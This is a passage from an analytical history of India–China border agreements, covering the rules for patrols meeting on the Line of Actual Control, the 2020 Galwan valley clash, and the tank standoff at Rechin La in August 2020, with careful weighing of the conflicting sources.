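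### What two patrols must do when they meet

India and China had not settled the line, so their armies needed a procedure that did not depend on where it was. Article VI(4) of the 1996 agreement required only self-restraint and immediate consultations when border troops came face to face. On 11 April 2005, the two countries turned this into a set procedure in a protocol, *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field*.

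To illustrate, suppose that ten Indian soldiers are walking to the farthest point on India's map when they meet twelve Chinese soldiers coming the other way. Under the 1993 agreement, whoever has crossed the LAC must pull back when cautioned. The Indians caution the Chinese, the Chinese caution the Indians, and since each patrol believes it is at home, nobody has to move. Article IV of the Protocol avoids the question of who has crossed. Whatever the reason for the encounter, both patrols must do the following, in this order:

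1. Stop what they are doing and advance no further.
2. Return to their bases, both at the same time.
3. Inform their own headquarters, which then consult the other side at once if necessary, through a border meeting or through diplomats.

Throughout the encounter, neither patrol may use or threaten force. They must be courteous and avoid provoking each other. They also may not put up marks or signs on the spot, which seems to rule out the old practice of leaving cigarette packs and food tins as markers.

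The drill's best feature is that both patrols turn round, so neither has to admit that it was on foreign soil and neither gains the ground. Its weak point is that they must leave at the same time. Nobody gives a signal, there is no deadline, and the Protocol does not cover what happens if one patrol stays. If the Indians leave and the Chinese do not, the Indians lose access to the place by obeying the rules. Each commander therefore has a reason to wait for the other side to move first, and this waiting turns a meeting into a face-off. The drill also assumes that both patrols have a base somewhere else, so it is of little help against soldiers who have brought tents and intend to stay.

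According to Hooda, however, it worked well for years. When patrols met in disputed areas, each declared that it was on its own territory, and both withdrew. The north bank of Pangong Tso, a lake in Ladakh, has a row of numbered spurs called Fingers. The Indians patrolled as far as Finger 8 and the Chinese as far as Finger 4, so both regularly used the stretch in between. Local commanders met to discuss patrol limits, construction and the behaviour of their troops.

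Hooda attributes the calm partly to the agreements and partly to both sides' wish to keep border incidents from damaging the wider relationship. Although the agreements did not start the calm, they gave young officers on patrol a way to withdraw without losing face, which they might not have found on their own.

The habit of not settling in disputed pockets was probably as important as the drill, because both sides can patrol the same ground only if neither stays on it. Hooda calls this a commitment, but none of the four texts includes it. They forbid activities beyond the LAC, but each army judges this by its own map, so neither would consider its own hut in the disputed strip a violation.

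### Tailing and exchange of fire

The fourth text, the *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (2013), dates from October 2013, when India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, visited Beijing. The two governments had negotiated it for about a year, during which their troops faced each other for three weeks at Depsang. Article VI, its best-known provision, says that neither side may follow or tail the other's patrols in areas where the two disagree about the LAC.

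Das explains that soldiers tail the other patrol after a face-off to make sure it leaves and to find out which routes and facilities it uses. He thinks any army is entitled to do this on land it considers its own, so giving it up is a tactical sacrifice, but a worthwhile one because a patrol followed closely by armed men may turn round and restart the quarrel. The logic of the clause, in his view, also implies that if neither side wants face-offs, neither should patrol ahead of its present positions. He admits this would amount to dropping claims to land an army does not hold, which neither government had agreed to do.

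Chinese newspapers welcomed the agreement. Indian opinion was split, and Das quotes commentators who called it a "surrender in Beijing" and a fraud on India. *An ambiguous border defence cooperation agreement with China*, an article in the Indian military magazine Salute, includes a more practical objection from Jayadeva Ranade, a member of India's National Security Advisory Board. He thought the ban on tailing would leave Indian troops unsure how to respond to an intruding patrol. He had a point, because a unit that may not follow a patrol can only let it go unobserved or block its way, and blocking it is more dangerous. The ban probably makes the end of a face-off safer but does little to prevent face-offs.

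Article VIII attracted less attention, although it comes closest to putting the no-firearms practice in writing. When troops come face to face in areas where the two sides disagree about the line, they must show "maximum self-restraint", use no force and "prevent exchange of fire or armed conflict". Unlike the 1996 firing ban, this duty has no two-kilometre limit, so it also covers the gap between the two bands in the five-kilometre example. But it applies only where the location of the LAC is in dispute, so it is narrower than the 2005 drill, which covers a face-off for any reason.

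India and China also agreed to exchange information on unmarked mines. None of the four texts specifically bans laying mines, although a mine can kill a soldier without anyone opening fire.

Indian officials said the agreement helped early on to settle an incident amicably near Chumar, in Ladakh, where Chinese troops detained some Indian porters and later released them. Hooda, however, writes that the agreement had little effect on the ground, because the older measures were already weakening when the two governments signed it.

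### Checking, penalties and leaving

In 1993 the two governments promised to agree on "effective verification measures", but none of the three later texts contains any. Neither side may send inspectors to visit the other's posts or count its guns. A government that has doubts about the other's conduct has the right to ask for clarification. Article IX of the 1996 agreement provided for such requests only through diplomats, but since 2013 governments can also make them through border meetings and other channels.

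The procedure for aircraft, for example, falls far short of an inspection. Under the 2005 Protocol, a side that believes a military plane has crossed the line may ask within 48 hours for a flag meeting, a meeting between officers at the border. The accused side then investigates itself and has four weeks to report its findings.

Two Indian analysts have proposed ways to fill this gap. Das suggested in 2014 that the two countries replace separate patrols of disputed ground with joint patrols and technical monitoring. Hooda suggested in 2023 that they allow drones and helicopters to fly over the disputed areas and place long-range cameras at agreed points. His proposal would probably need an exception to Article V, which counts reconnaissance aircraft as combat aircraft and bars them from flying within ten kilometres of the Line of Actual Control.

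The texts also provide for no penalties, court or arbitrator. If one side breaks a rule, no clause lets the other suspend that rule until the first side complies again. Either side can, however, leave the 1996 agreement by giving six months' written notice. The 2005 Protocol would then lapse automatically, ending both the firing ban and the drill for patrols. The 1993 promise not to use force would remain, because that agreement has no withdrawal clause. The duty to prevent an exchange of fire in a face-off would also remain, because the 2013 agreement ends only if both governments consent. Short of giving notice, the only formal steps open to a government that objects to a breach are asking for an explanation and holding more talks.

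## From shoving matches to the deaths at Galwan, 2013 to June 2020

Between 2013 and June 2020, confrontations between soldiers on the India–China border escalated from blocking each other with tents to killing each other with clubs. No one has shown that either side fired a shot. The 1996 firing ban held during this period, but the broader 1993 promise not to use force gradually broke down.

### From tents to stones

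In April 2013 a small party of Chinese soldiers pitched tents at Depsang, well inside the LAC as India draws it. Indian troops set up their own camp opposite, and the two camps stayed for three weeks. More standoffs followed in September 2014, while China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting India, and in 2015. None of them led to deaths, but it is hard to judge who gained from them. Carnegie India (2023), a think tank in New Delhi, points out that the governments never published the terms on which their troops withdrew. If India made concessions to get the Chinese to leave Depsang, then China gained by camping there.

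In 2017, a Chinese crew began to extend a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim, and Indian soldiers walked in from Sikkim to block the work. The standoff lasted 73 days. On 15 August, during the standoff, Indian and Chinese patrols met beside Pangong Tso in Ladakh. The soldiers punched and kicked each other and threw stones, but again they did not fire.

Throwing stones clearly breached the 2005 patrol procedures, but it was only slightly worse than shoving, and neither government withdrew from the agreements over it. Such encounters were also becoming more likely. India counted more than 660 Chinese violations of its own version of the LAC in 2019, well above its count for 2018.

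### How an army gains ground without firing

The political scientist Dan Altman's theory of crises, set out in his article *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), fits these standoffs well. It puts more weight on manoeuvre than the established view does. Each side has some idea which acts would make the other use force, and it looks for gains that stop short of them. The typical move is a fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants and leaves its rival to decide whether to take it back. In the established view, as the academic review forum ISSF summarises it, states in a crisis try to signal their resolve, often through brinkmanship, so that the other side believes their threats.

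During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, for example, each side made a move that left any first shot to the other. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into the western part of the city. An armed Western convoy might have had to shoot its way through, so the Western powers flew in supplies instead. The Soviet Union could then have stopped the supplies only by shooting down aircraft.

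Suppose that ten Chinese soldiers camp on a disputed strip that both armies patrol. India can accept the camp and, over time, lose access to the strip. It can camp opposite, which keeps the Chinese from going further but leaves them where they are. Or it can pull the tents down, which probably means a fight with the soldiers. If both sides expect that fight to involve fists and not rifles, the Chinese risk much less by staying. The firing ban therefore tends to help whichever army gets there first. It also helped India at Doklam, where unarmed blocking was enough to stop China from building a road.

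The American research firm NSI (2018) drew on Altman's work in slides on how to deter such moves. NSI argued that a state with a credible threat against an open attack may still have none against a fait accompli. It often favoured tripwires, small forces placed so that nobody can take the ground without fighting them, but warned that deploying one can itself be a provocation and a fait accompli. This is a serious problem on the LAC, because China often claims the ground where India would want to station a tripwire.

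The tactic also depends on judging correctly what the other side will fight over. Both armies knew what a gunshot would mean, but they had a much poorer idea of what would happen if one tore down the other's tent.

### The fights of May 2020

Soldiers fought at Pangong Tso again on 5 May 2020, with fists and stones. Indian media later reported that about 72 Indians were injured. On 10 May, scores of men brawled at Naku La in Sikkim, far to the east, and India counted four Indian and seven Chinese soldiers among the injured. An Indian army spokesman described the brawl as the kind of short face-off that happens on an unsettled border and said local commanders had resolved it.

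ThePrint's *India changes rules of engagement at LAC after Galwan Valley clash* reports that after the Pangong fight, the Indian army gave its soldiers there light riot gear, including body armour, shields and fibre lathis, the long batons Indian police carry. This was a sensible way to protect them, but it also equipped them for another brawl. It is an early sign of what this literature calls substitution, in which a side uses means that a rule does not cover to gain what the rule was meant to prevent. The firing ban, which soldiers still obeyed, did not cover batons.

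A larger confrontation had meanwhile begun in the Galwan valley. China objected to a road India was building there, which branched off the all-weather road from Leh, Ladakh's main town, to the outpost of Daulat Beg Oldi. Indian newspapers reported 70 to 80 Chinese tents in the valley, along with heavy vehicles and monitoring equipment. The Chinese also wanted an observation post near Patrolling Point 14, one of the numbered places that Indian patrols visit. HuffPost India's sources said such a post would put the main road within range of Chinese fire. Its military value therefore lay in a possible future war, when neither side would follow the firing ban.

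### What the commanders agreed on 6 June

Senior commanders of the two armies met on 6 June and agreed to pull back in stages, but they did not publish the text of the agreement. According to Indian press reports in Newslaundry's *India-China clash* (2020), they created a buffer zone between the LAC and the junction of the Galwan and Shyok rivers, with Indian troops to stay west of the junction and Chinese troops east of the LAC. They also agreed to withdraw from Patrolling Points 14, 15 and 17.

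Zhao Lijian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said that India had promised not to cross the mouth of the Galwan to patrol or build, and that the two sides had agreed to put up observation posts on either side of it. According to Zhao, India then broke its word and demanded that China dismantle its post (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020*, 2020).

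The Galwan's mouth is its junction with the Shyok, so under both versions Indian soldiers had to stay out of the same stretch of the valley. The versions differ over whether the Chinese had to stay out as well. A Chinese post near Point 14 would have broken the terms reported in the Indian newspapers. Under Zhao's version, China was entitled to its post, and the Indians who came to remove it were in breach. The commanders had no common map and may also have left with different ideas of what they had agreed.

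Accounts differ on when the Chinese set up the post. Siddiqui (2020), in *‘Armed’ but hands bound by protocol*, reports that they pitched a tent near Point 14 soon after the fight at Pangong on 5 May. According to Newslaundry, India Today dated the new post to early in the week after the commanders' meeting. If the tent had been there since May, the Chinese were slow to leave, but if they pitched it in June, they came back after agreeing to go.

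### The fighting on 15 June

Colonel Santosh Babu, who commanded the 16th battalion of the Bihar Regiment, was to make sure that the Chinese had left. Nearly everything known about what followed comes from Indian officers and officials, most of them anonymous, who disagree about times and numbers.

Siddiqui's sources give the clearest sequence of events. Talks between local commanders had ended without a result, and at 4 p.m. the Indians asked the Chinese to move back from Point 14. At about 5.30 Babu went there with around 70 soldiers and cited the agreement of 6 June. An argument followed and turned into pushing. When Babu and his men tried to take down the tent, someone hit him on the head with a rod, and a general fight broke out.

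In other accounts, the Chinese had prepared an ambush. Rediff (2020) says that Babu had only 20 men with him. An Indian official told The Hindu that the Chinese had dammed small streams and released the water, and had thrown boulders. In his version, Babu had destroyed the tent two days earlier, which would have given the Chinese two days to plan their response. A fight that began while Indian soldiers were pulling at the tent could have started without any plan.

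At first the Indians outnumbered the Chinese. Then Chinese reinforcements arrived with clubs, rocks and sticks wrapped in barbed wire. The Quint also reports iron rods and clubs studded with nails. The Indians called for help from a post about three kilometres away, but by Siddiqui's account they were now outnumbered. His source says the violence lasted until close to midnight. Banerjee, a reporter for The Tribune, wrote that it began at night, ended in the early hours of Tuesday and involved more than 900 troops on each side. Other reports put the total at up to 600.

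Rediff describes a long second phase in which the Indians recovered from their early losses and chased the Chinese up the valley for most of the night. According to the article, half a dozen Indian soldiers went so far that they did not find their way back until late the next evening. It also compares the Indian tactics to those of Henry V at Agincourt, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution. But reinforcements on foot take time to arrive, so the fight was plausibly a series of clashes with pauses between them.

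The terrain made the fighting much more dangerous. Bhatia (2020), a retired lieutenant general and former director general of military operations in the Indian army, places it on a knife-edge ridge at more than 4,600 metres. (Siddiqui gives 14,000 feet, or about 4,300 metres.) Some soldiers fell off the cliff, some of them into the Galwan River. In the dark, their comrades could not rescue everyone from the freezing water, and they recovered bodies only on Tuesday afternoon. Shekhawat, an Indian brigadier, later described smashed skulls and men who drowned after their opponents pushed them into icy rivers. Greater Kashmir reports that he told soldiers to prepare for more fighting of this kind.

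### The dead, the injured and the captives

On the afternoon of 16 June, the Indian army announced three deaths, including Babu's. At about 10.20 that night it raised the number to 20, saying that the other 17 had been "critically injured" and then exposed to sub-zero temperatures. For many of these men, the cold and the delay in reaching them probably mattered as much as the blows. The limit on weapons did not keep the number of deaths low in a place where a shove could kill. Twenty Indians died at Galwan without a shot being fired, five times as many as died by gunfire at Tulung La in 1975.

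Another 76 Indians were injured, 18 of them seriously. ThePrint reported that the Chinese had captured ten Indian soldiers and released them on Thursday 18 June after negotiations. Other Indian media said that four of the ten were officers. The Indian army denied that China had detained anyone. Asked the same question, Zhao said that China held no Indian personnel "at present" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 19, 2020*, 2020), which doesn't rule out a release the day before. V. K. Singh, an Indian minister and former army chief, said that India had also captured and returned some Chinese soldiers, but this remains unconfirmed.

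China gave no figure for its own dead for eight months. On 19 February 2021 its Central Military Commission announced posthumous awards for four soldiers who had died in the clash. These four deaths are certain, because the Chinese authorities had no reason to invent them, but they did have reasons to leave others out, so four is best treated as a minimum. In the Carnegie India study, Mehta (2023) counts at least five.

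The higher estimates vary a lot in quality. The best source is American intelligence officials, because they had their own means of finding out and less of a stake than the two armies. But their assessment reached the public only through the press, and the usual figure of 35 may be for casualties, which can include the wounded. Indian estimates range from 25 to 40 killed, but India was a party to the fight and has not published its evidence. Bhatia claims, without giving a source, that the Chinese suffered more than double India's casualties. The retired general H. S. Panag mentions 43 Chinese casualties but calls the reports unconfirmed.

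In 2022, The Klaxon, an Australian newspaper, reported at least 41 Chinese deaths. Its article relied on researchers who had collected posts from Chinese social media, which is weak evidence for such an exact number. The figure of 45 from TASS, the Russian state news agency, deserves no weight because TASS later acknowledged copying it from Indian claims. China may well have lost more than four men, but the larger numbers do not confirm one another, since several come from the same Indian sources.

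### Two official accounts

The foreign ministers, S. Jaishankar and Wang Yi, spoke by telephone on 17 June. India's Ministry of External Affairs published its record of the call as *Phone call between External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar and Foreign Minister of China* (2020), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *State Councilor and Foreign Minister Wang Yi Speaks with Minister of External Affairs* (2020). Zhao's two press conferences give more of China's account.

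| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the site? | On India's side of the LAC | The whole valley is on China's side |
| Who caused the tension? | China, by trying to change the facts on the ground | India, by building roads and bridges from April and crossing the LAC on 6 May |
| What happened after 6 June? | Chinese troops tried to put up a structure | India broke its promise and demanded that China remove its observation post |
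| What happened on 15 June? | China took "pre-meditated and planned action" | Indian troops demolished Chinese tents and attacked the men who came to negotiate |
| What should happen next? | China should reassess its actions and correct them | India should investigate and punish those responsible |

The Indian and Chinese accounts overlap more than their language suggests. Both include a Chinese structure, and each side says the other broke an understanding. The Indian official who spoke to Siddiqui also said that Indian soldiers had tried to take the tent down, which is close to what Zhao said on 24 June. Wang had not mentioned tents a week earlier. The two sides disagree mainly about who struck first, and no neutral witness was present.

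India's claim of premeditation has some support, since the nail-studded clubs must have been made beforehand. This shows that the Chinese expected a fight at some point, but not that they had planned one for that evening. India had handed out batons at Pangong for the same reason. U.S. News & World Report wrote that American intelligence agencies believed General Zhao Zongqi, the head of China's Western Theater Command, had approved the operation. If true, this would be strong evidence for India's claim, but the agencies have not published their assessment.

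Prime Minister Narendra Modi then weakened India's case on 19 June by saying that nobody had intruded into Indian territory or taken an Indian post, although his foreign ministry had just complained of a Chinese structure on India's side. China restated its claim to the whole valley, as The Tribune's *After Modi says no incursions, China claims Galwan Valley* reported. Modi's office later said he had meant to praise the soldiers who foiled the attempted intrusion.

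### Were the Indian soldiers armed?

On 16 June, sources in India's defence ministry told reporters that the soldiers at Galwan had been unarmed. They hinted that senior officers had told troops not to take firearms to meetings about disengagement. On the morning of 18 June, Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, asked why the government had sent unarmed soldiers to their deaths.

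Jaishankar answered that afternoon, "All troops on border duty always carry arms, especially when leaving post" (Rediff, *Border troops always carry arms, clarifies Jaishankar*, 2020). He wrote that the soldiers at Galwan had done so and had followed a "long-standing practice" of not using firearms in face-offs. He mentioned the 1996 and 2005 agreements in brackets. Giving the practice more weight than the agreements seems right, since the practice came first.

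Panag, a former head of the army's Northern Command, which is responsible for Ladakh, objected in an article for ThePrint. He argued that the 1996 agreement covers border policing in normal times, but that by June 2020 China was carrying out a military operation, which India wrongly treated as a border incident. In his view, a commander whose men or territory are under threat may use every weapon he has, including artillery.

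The text of the agreement supports Panag less than he suggests, because it makes no exception for military operations or self-defence. His better argument is that no army would expect its soldiers to let themselves be beaten to death to honour a clause that also deals with hunting and blasting. Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* (2020) cites some critics who made a similar point, that the articles set out peacetime procedures, not norms for a violent clash.

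Panag did not accept that the men had carried their weapons, and wrote that the military leadership had deliberately decided against it. He told Siddiqui that under the agreements soldiers should not carry firearms to meetings, but wrote in ThePrint, correctly, that the 1996 agreement does not restrict carrying weapons.

Bhatia, however, insists that every patrol along the LAC carries weapons and that Babu's did too. ThePrint's sources said that in practice not everyone on patrol carried a loaded firearm, which could reconcile the two claims. Some of Babu's men may have had rifles while others did not, or the rifles may have been unloaded. According to ThePrint's *The truth of Galwan must come out*, the Economic Times reported in August that the army had held a court of inquiry into the clash, but the army denied it. No public inquiry has settled whether Babu's men were armed.

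### Why nobody fired

It is fairly certain that neither side fired. The Indian army said the next day that there had been no shooting, and neither government has accused the other of it, as each did after the clashes of 1967 and 1975. Why neither side fired is much less certain. A good explanation has to cover both the Indian and the Chinese troops, although the public argument was almost entirely about the Indians.

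If the Indians had left their rifles behind, that would explain why Babu's party did not shoot in the first minutes. We would still need to explain why the Chinese did not shoot, and why neither side did in the hours that followed, when both sent for reinforcements who could have brought guns from their posts.

Orders are a more promising explanation. Bhatia quotes the Indian army's standing instructions: "Use of weapons will not be resorted to during normal Faceoffs". He adds that Galwan was not normal, that the leaders on the spot could have opened fire, and that any soldier may shoot in self-defence. But somebody had to decide that the face-off had stopped being normal, and the officer best placed to do so was hit on the head at the start, if Siddiqui's source is right. The others had to decide for themselves in the dark, beside a river that Aroor and Singh's *A first-hand account of the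 Galwan Clash* describes as roaring loudly and steadily.

A commentator in ThePrint's *Galwan lesson for Indian soldiers* thought that instructions not to escalate had probably held the men back, and advised soldiers not to wait for orders in future. A security official asked Siddiqui who had given the order not to fire, and nobody has answered him in public. China has not published its troops' orders. They had orders not to fire first in 1965, but that is weak evidence of what their orders were in 2020.

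Liu, in *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?*, attributes the restraint on firing to the 1996 agreement. But the general ban on force also covers clubs, so respect for the texts alone cannot explain why soldiers broke that ban but not the ban on firing. A first shot is a clearer escalation than a harder blow, which can explain the difference, and the agreements probably made that contrast even plainer by putting the ban on firing in writing.

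Bhatia himself thinks nobody fired because the two sides were too close together on the ridge at Galwan. Anyone who shot risked hitting his own comrades, and Indian soldiers learn never to take that risk. The 1967 clash at Nathu La lends this some support. The two sides scuffled there too, but the machine-gun fire began only after the Chinese had walked back to their bunkers.

But soldiers mixed together in a fight can still fire into the air, and there are no reports of warning shots that night. Darkness does not explain the lack of gunfire at the start either, if the fight began at 5:30 on a June afternoon. And if there were pauses while reinforcements arrived, or a chase along the valley, the two sides must have stood apart at times and could have fired as the Chinese did at Nathu La.

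Fear of escalation probably affected soldiers and commanders differently. Both armies had brought up troops and artillery in the weeks before, so commanders knew that an exchange of fire might spread beyond the valley. A soldier on the ridge was more immediately worried that the men a few metres away would shoot back. The Chinese had little to gain from shooting while they had more men and better clubs. The Indians had much more reason to shoot at that stage, but did not. If Rediff's story of the chase is even partly true, the Chinese were later losing and did not shoot either. Restraint by the losing side is much better evidence of a shared limit than restraint by the winning side.

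The remaining explanation is habit, which is hard to prove but fits the facts best. The same armies had fought at Pangong in 2017 and at Pangong and Naku La a few weeks before Galwan, each time without guns, and soldiers on both sides had good reason to think the next fight would go the same way. The clubs are the strongest evidence for this, because it makes little sense to bring nail-studded clubs to a fight in which the other side may use rifles. The men who made them were counting on their opponents not to shoot, and planned to hurt them as badly as they could without shooting either. Not shooting was therefore a tacit limit in Schelling's sense.

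Habit, orders and the crush on the ridge could together have kept the soldiers from firing, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. The row that followed shows that the soldiers' habit of not firing had much less support at home. Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, praised the troops' restraint and valour in a statement to parliament that the Indian Embassy in the UAE published. But opposition politicians and retired generals asked why armed men had let others club them to death, and within days of the clash India told China that its rules of engagement had changed.

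## Looser orders, warning shots and tanks at Rechin La, June 2020 to February 2021

The Galwan clash weakened the limit on firearms even though nobody had broken it. Schelling was mainly concerned with breaches of such limits, but in June 2020 the Indians had kept the limit and lost twenty men, and many people in India concluded that keeping it had been a mistake. Over the next eight months, India loosened its orders, soldiers fired into the air, and Chinese tanks drove to within a few hundred metres of an Indian position, but there is no report of one soldier shooting another.

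### New orders for Indian commanders

On 20 June ThePrint reported that India had changed its rules of engagement. One source said that the commander on the ground was now free to choose his own tactics. Another said that India had told China, through officers and diplomats, that it would answer any violence forcefully. The next day Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, met the heads of the armed forces. Onmanorama's *Govt changes Rules of Engagement across LAC, firearms may be used* carried a narrower account from government sources, in which commanders could allow firearms in rare, "extraordinary situations" and the army was likely to tell the Chinese about the change soon. The sources, all unnamed, disagree about how much freedom commanders had and whether China already knew.

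India changed only its own orders and remained in the 1996 agreement, so a commander who used his new freedom to fire within two kilometres of the LAC would still have broken the agreement's firing ban. But the government sources said Indian troops would no longer follow the wider practice of not using firearms in face-offs.

The change made sense as a deterrent, because after June Chinese soldiers could no longer count on the Indians not to shoot, as the men who brought nail-studded clubs to Galwan had. But a soldier who thinks his opponent may shoot has a reason to bring a loaded rifle and, if things go badly, to use it first. The word "extraordinary" increased this danger, because a Chinese patrol could not tell which situations an Indian officer would consider extraordinary. Schelling expected intermediate rules of this sort to fail. Some of the vagueness may have been deliberate, since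 a precise threshold would have shown the Chinese how far they could safely go.

On 23 June, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times replied with *India Lifting Arms Rules at Border Endangers Its Own Security* (2020). The article is based on an interview with Lin Minwang, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, so it is not a government statement. The newspaper warned that if India opened fire, "the Chinese side will have no hesitation". It also argued that the border rules had encouraged the Indian army to provoke Chinese troops, and that if India broke them, China could end India's "salami tactic" of taking disputed ground slice by slice. Indian commentators accuse China of the same tactic. If both sides suspect that a ban on shooting mainly protects the other's encroachments, neither has much reason to defend it.

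The article also misquotes the 1996 agreement, which says neither side may "hunt with guns or explosives" within two kilometres of the LAC. The article replaces "hunt" with "patrol", which would make every armed patrol near the line, Chinese or Indian, a violation even if no one fired.

### The race for the Kailash heights

The Kailash Range is south of Pangong Tso. Whoever held its heights could dominate the Spanggur Gap and the Chinese garrison at Moldo, but neither army occupied them until the end of August 2020, according to ThePrint's *August 29-30, 2020* (2026). After Galwan, Indian planners identified at least half a dozen places along the LAC where their troops could gain an advantage. The government approved a plan, and in early August a small team from the army's strike corps flew to Ladakh. Army special forces and the Special Frontier Force, which consists largely of Tibetan refugees,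 joined the team.

In ThePrint's account, Chinese soldiers moved first and climbed two features called Black Top and Helmet. Indian troops then made a move on the north bank of the lake, which drew Chinese attention there. On the night of 29 August, Indian troops began to occupy the heights to the south, including Mukhpari and the passes of Rechin La and Rezang La. China also sent troops up, but they arrived too late. China regarded the operation as an incursion across the border.

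By getting there first, India achieved a fait accompli of the kind Altman describes. By the evening of 30 August, Chinese soldiers were digging in below the Indian positions, about 500 metres away.

### The night of 31 August

General Manoj Naravane, then India's army chief, describes what happened next in his memoir, *Four Stars of Destiny*. The news agency PTI published excerpts in December 2023, and ThePrint's *‘Nearing breaking point’* quotes them at length. On the afternoon of 31 August, Indian soldiers saw Chinese tanks near Moldo. Indian tank crews at a nearby base received orders to move up to Rechin La.

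At 8.15 p.m. Lieutenant General Yogesh Joshi, who headed the Northern Command, rang Naravane. Four Chinese tanks with infantry were slowly climbing the track towards the pass. The Indians had fired an illuminating round, but the tanks had kept coming. Naravane had orders not to open fire "till cleared from the very top". Over the next half hour he spoke to Singh, the foreign minister S. Jaishankar, the national security adviser Ajit Doval and the chief of defence staff, General Bipin Rawat, and asked each of them what his orders were.

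By 9.10 the tanks were less than a kilometre from the top. At 9.25 Naravane rang Singh again and asked for clear directions, but according to The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth* (2026), he got none. Meanwhile, the Indians exchanged hotline messages with the Chinese commander, Major General Liu Lin. These included a proposal that neither side move further and that the local commanders meet at the pass at 9.30 the next morning. Naravane passed the proposal on to Singh and Doval at 10 p.m.

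Ten minutes later Joshi reported that the tanks had started moving again and were about 500 metres away. He thought only medium artillery could stop them, and his guns were ready.

Singh rang back at about 10.30 and said that he had spoken to Prime Minister Narendra Modi and that it was "purely a military decision". He told Naravane in Hindi to do whatever he thought appropriate. Naravane writes that he sat in silence for a few minutes and asked himself whether he really wanted to start a war. He then told Joshi that India could not fire first, because this would give China an excuse to escalate and to portray India as the aggressor. He ordered Joshi to send a few tanks onto the forward slope of the pass and lower their guns until the Chinese were looking into the barrels. The Chinese tanks stopped a few hundred metres from the top. Naravane calls the encounter a game of bluff that China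 lost, and thinks the Chinese tanks were too light to stand up to the Indian ones.

Lowering the guns was a threat of force, but it did not breach the separate ban on firing. Naravane could stop the advance this way only because he had heavier tanks within reach of the pass. An army without them would have had to choose between firing artillery and retreating.

The Chinese tanks also moved very slowly, covering roughly half a kilometre between 9.10 and 10.10 on Naravane's figures. The steep track may explain this, but a slow advance would also suit a commander who wanted to see how the Indians reacted before he committed himself.

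### What the memoir is worth as evidence

This is one participant's rather flattering account. Hindustan Times' *‘Enjoyed writing memoir, hope it is cleared for publication’* reports that in April 2026 Naravane said he had written the book "purely on the basis of memory", that it was not official history, and that he had not made notes throughout his service. Yet the excerpts give times to within five minutes, so either he had some record of that evening or the times are less exact than they look.

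Joshi confirms the general picture. In a television interview in February 2021, he said that the two countries had been on the brink of war on 31 August. His gunners could see the Chinese coming up, he said, and the hardest thing was not to pull the trigger (quoted in OdishaBytes' *India And China Were On The Brink Of War*). But he also said that the army had "an absolutely free hand", which is hard to reconcile with Naravane's orders. Perhaps he meant a free hand to occupy ground, not to shoot. ThePrint's 2026 article also describes warning fire, which Naravane does not mention in the excerpts about that evening. According to the article, the Chinese fired into the air first, and the Indians replied with several rounds into the air and a rocket at a mountain peak. All of these accounts come from Indian sources.

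The memoir became a political issue after The Caravan, an Indian magazine, published an essay about it on 31 January 2026. Two days later Rahul Gandhi, by then leader of the opposition, tried to read from the essay in the Lok Sabha. Singh objected that Gandhi could not quote from an unpublished book. The Speaker agreed, and the row ended the day's sitting (Hindustan Times' *‘Between publisher and MoD’* (2026)). Politicians from the governing party accused Gandhi of misleading the House and belittling the armed forces, according to Nagaland Post's *Rahul-Govt showdown over former Army Chief’s book* (2026). On 6 February the parliamentary affairs minister, Kiren Rijiju, said nobody should use sensitive defence matters as political tools (News On AIR's *Union Minister Kiren Rijiju condemns LoP Rahul Gandhi for disrupting proceedings* (2026)). In these reports the ministers attack Gandhi for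 using the book but do not offer a different timeline of the night.

The publisher had planned to release the memoir in April 2024. Sarin (2026), in *2020-24*, found that of 35 books by retired soldiers sent to the defence ministry's army unit for approval since 2020, only Naravane's was still waiting. It was still unpublished in September 2026, when New Lines Magazine's *Penguin India’s About-Face on Sonia Gandhi’s Memoir Fits a Pattern* described it as stuck with the ministry. The excerpts seem to be genuine, since Naravane has repeatedly confirmed that he wrote the book. But historians cannot yet check them against the whole text, let alone the army's records.

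### Who may give permission to fire

The release authority is the person or office that must give permission before soldiers use a weapon. In June, officials had told reporters that commanders on the ground would be the release authority. By 31 August, if Naravane is right, it was the government in Delhi. The Chinese may therefore have faced an army under much tighter orders than those they had heard about.

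ThePrint's *Why Rahul Gandhi wasn’t allowed to read an excerpt from General Naravane’s* (2026) quotes the one exception, which let "that detachment and that detachment alone" fire in self-defence as a last resort if its own safety was at stake. This seems sensible, because soldiers under attack do not have to wait for a telephone call. The post on the next hill may not join in and the artillery does not fire, so a shooting could stay limited to a few men in one place.

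Keeping the authority at the top also took the decision away from the people under the most pressure. Joshi had tanks coming towards his men and wanted to use artillery. Naravane was in his study in Delhi with a map, thinking about how the first shot would look to the rest of the world. Shelling the tanks might have been sound tactics, but it could have started a war that the government had not decided to fight.

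The drawback is delay. More than two hours passed between Joshi's first call and Singh's answer. At walking pace, the tanks would have covered the last kilometre in about 15 minutes and reached the pass before 9.30, while Naravane was still asking for orders. The soldiers at the top would then have had to decide in the dark whether their safety was at stake, and the decision to fire would have fallen to a frightened junior officer after all. An opponent who knows that permission takes hours can also use the time to take ground.

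Amitabh Dubey, the Congress party member who wrote the article quoting the exception, calls Modi's answer an "unprecedented abdication of responsibility". He also reports that parts of the Indian media took the opposite view, that the prime minister had trusted the man on the spot. Naravane complains of being "handed a hot potato", but Deccan Herald's *Storm over a memoir* (2026) points out that he does not directly blame the political leadership. Delegating the decision to the army chief was defensible, but doing it at 10.30 was much less so, because Naravane had believed for two hours that he was waiting for someone else to decide.

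That night therefore only partly supports the idea that central control prevents war. Until 10.30, the orders kept the artillery from firing. After that, Naravane was free to use it and chose not to. A more aggressive general with the same permission might have accepted Joshi's advice.

### Shots in the air

The first shots on the border in 45 years had probably been fired a day earlier. Naravane writes that on 30 August at Mukhpari the Chinese fired two rounds and the Indians three, which the media did not notice. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no shots were fired.

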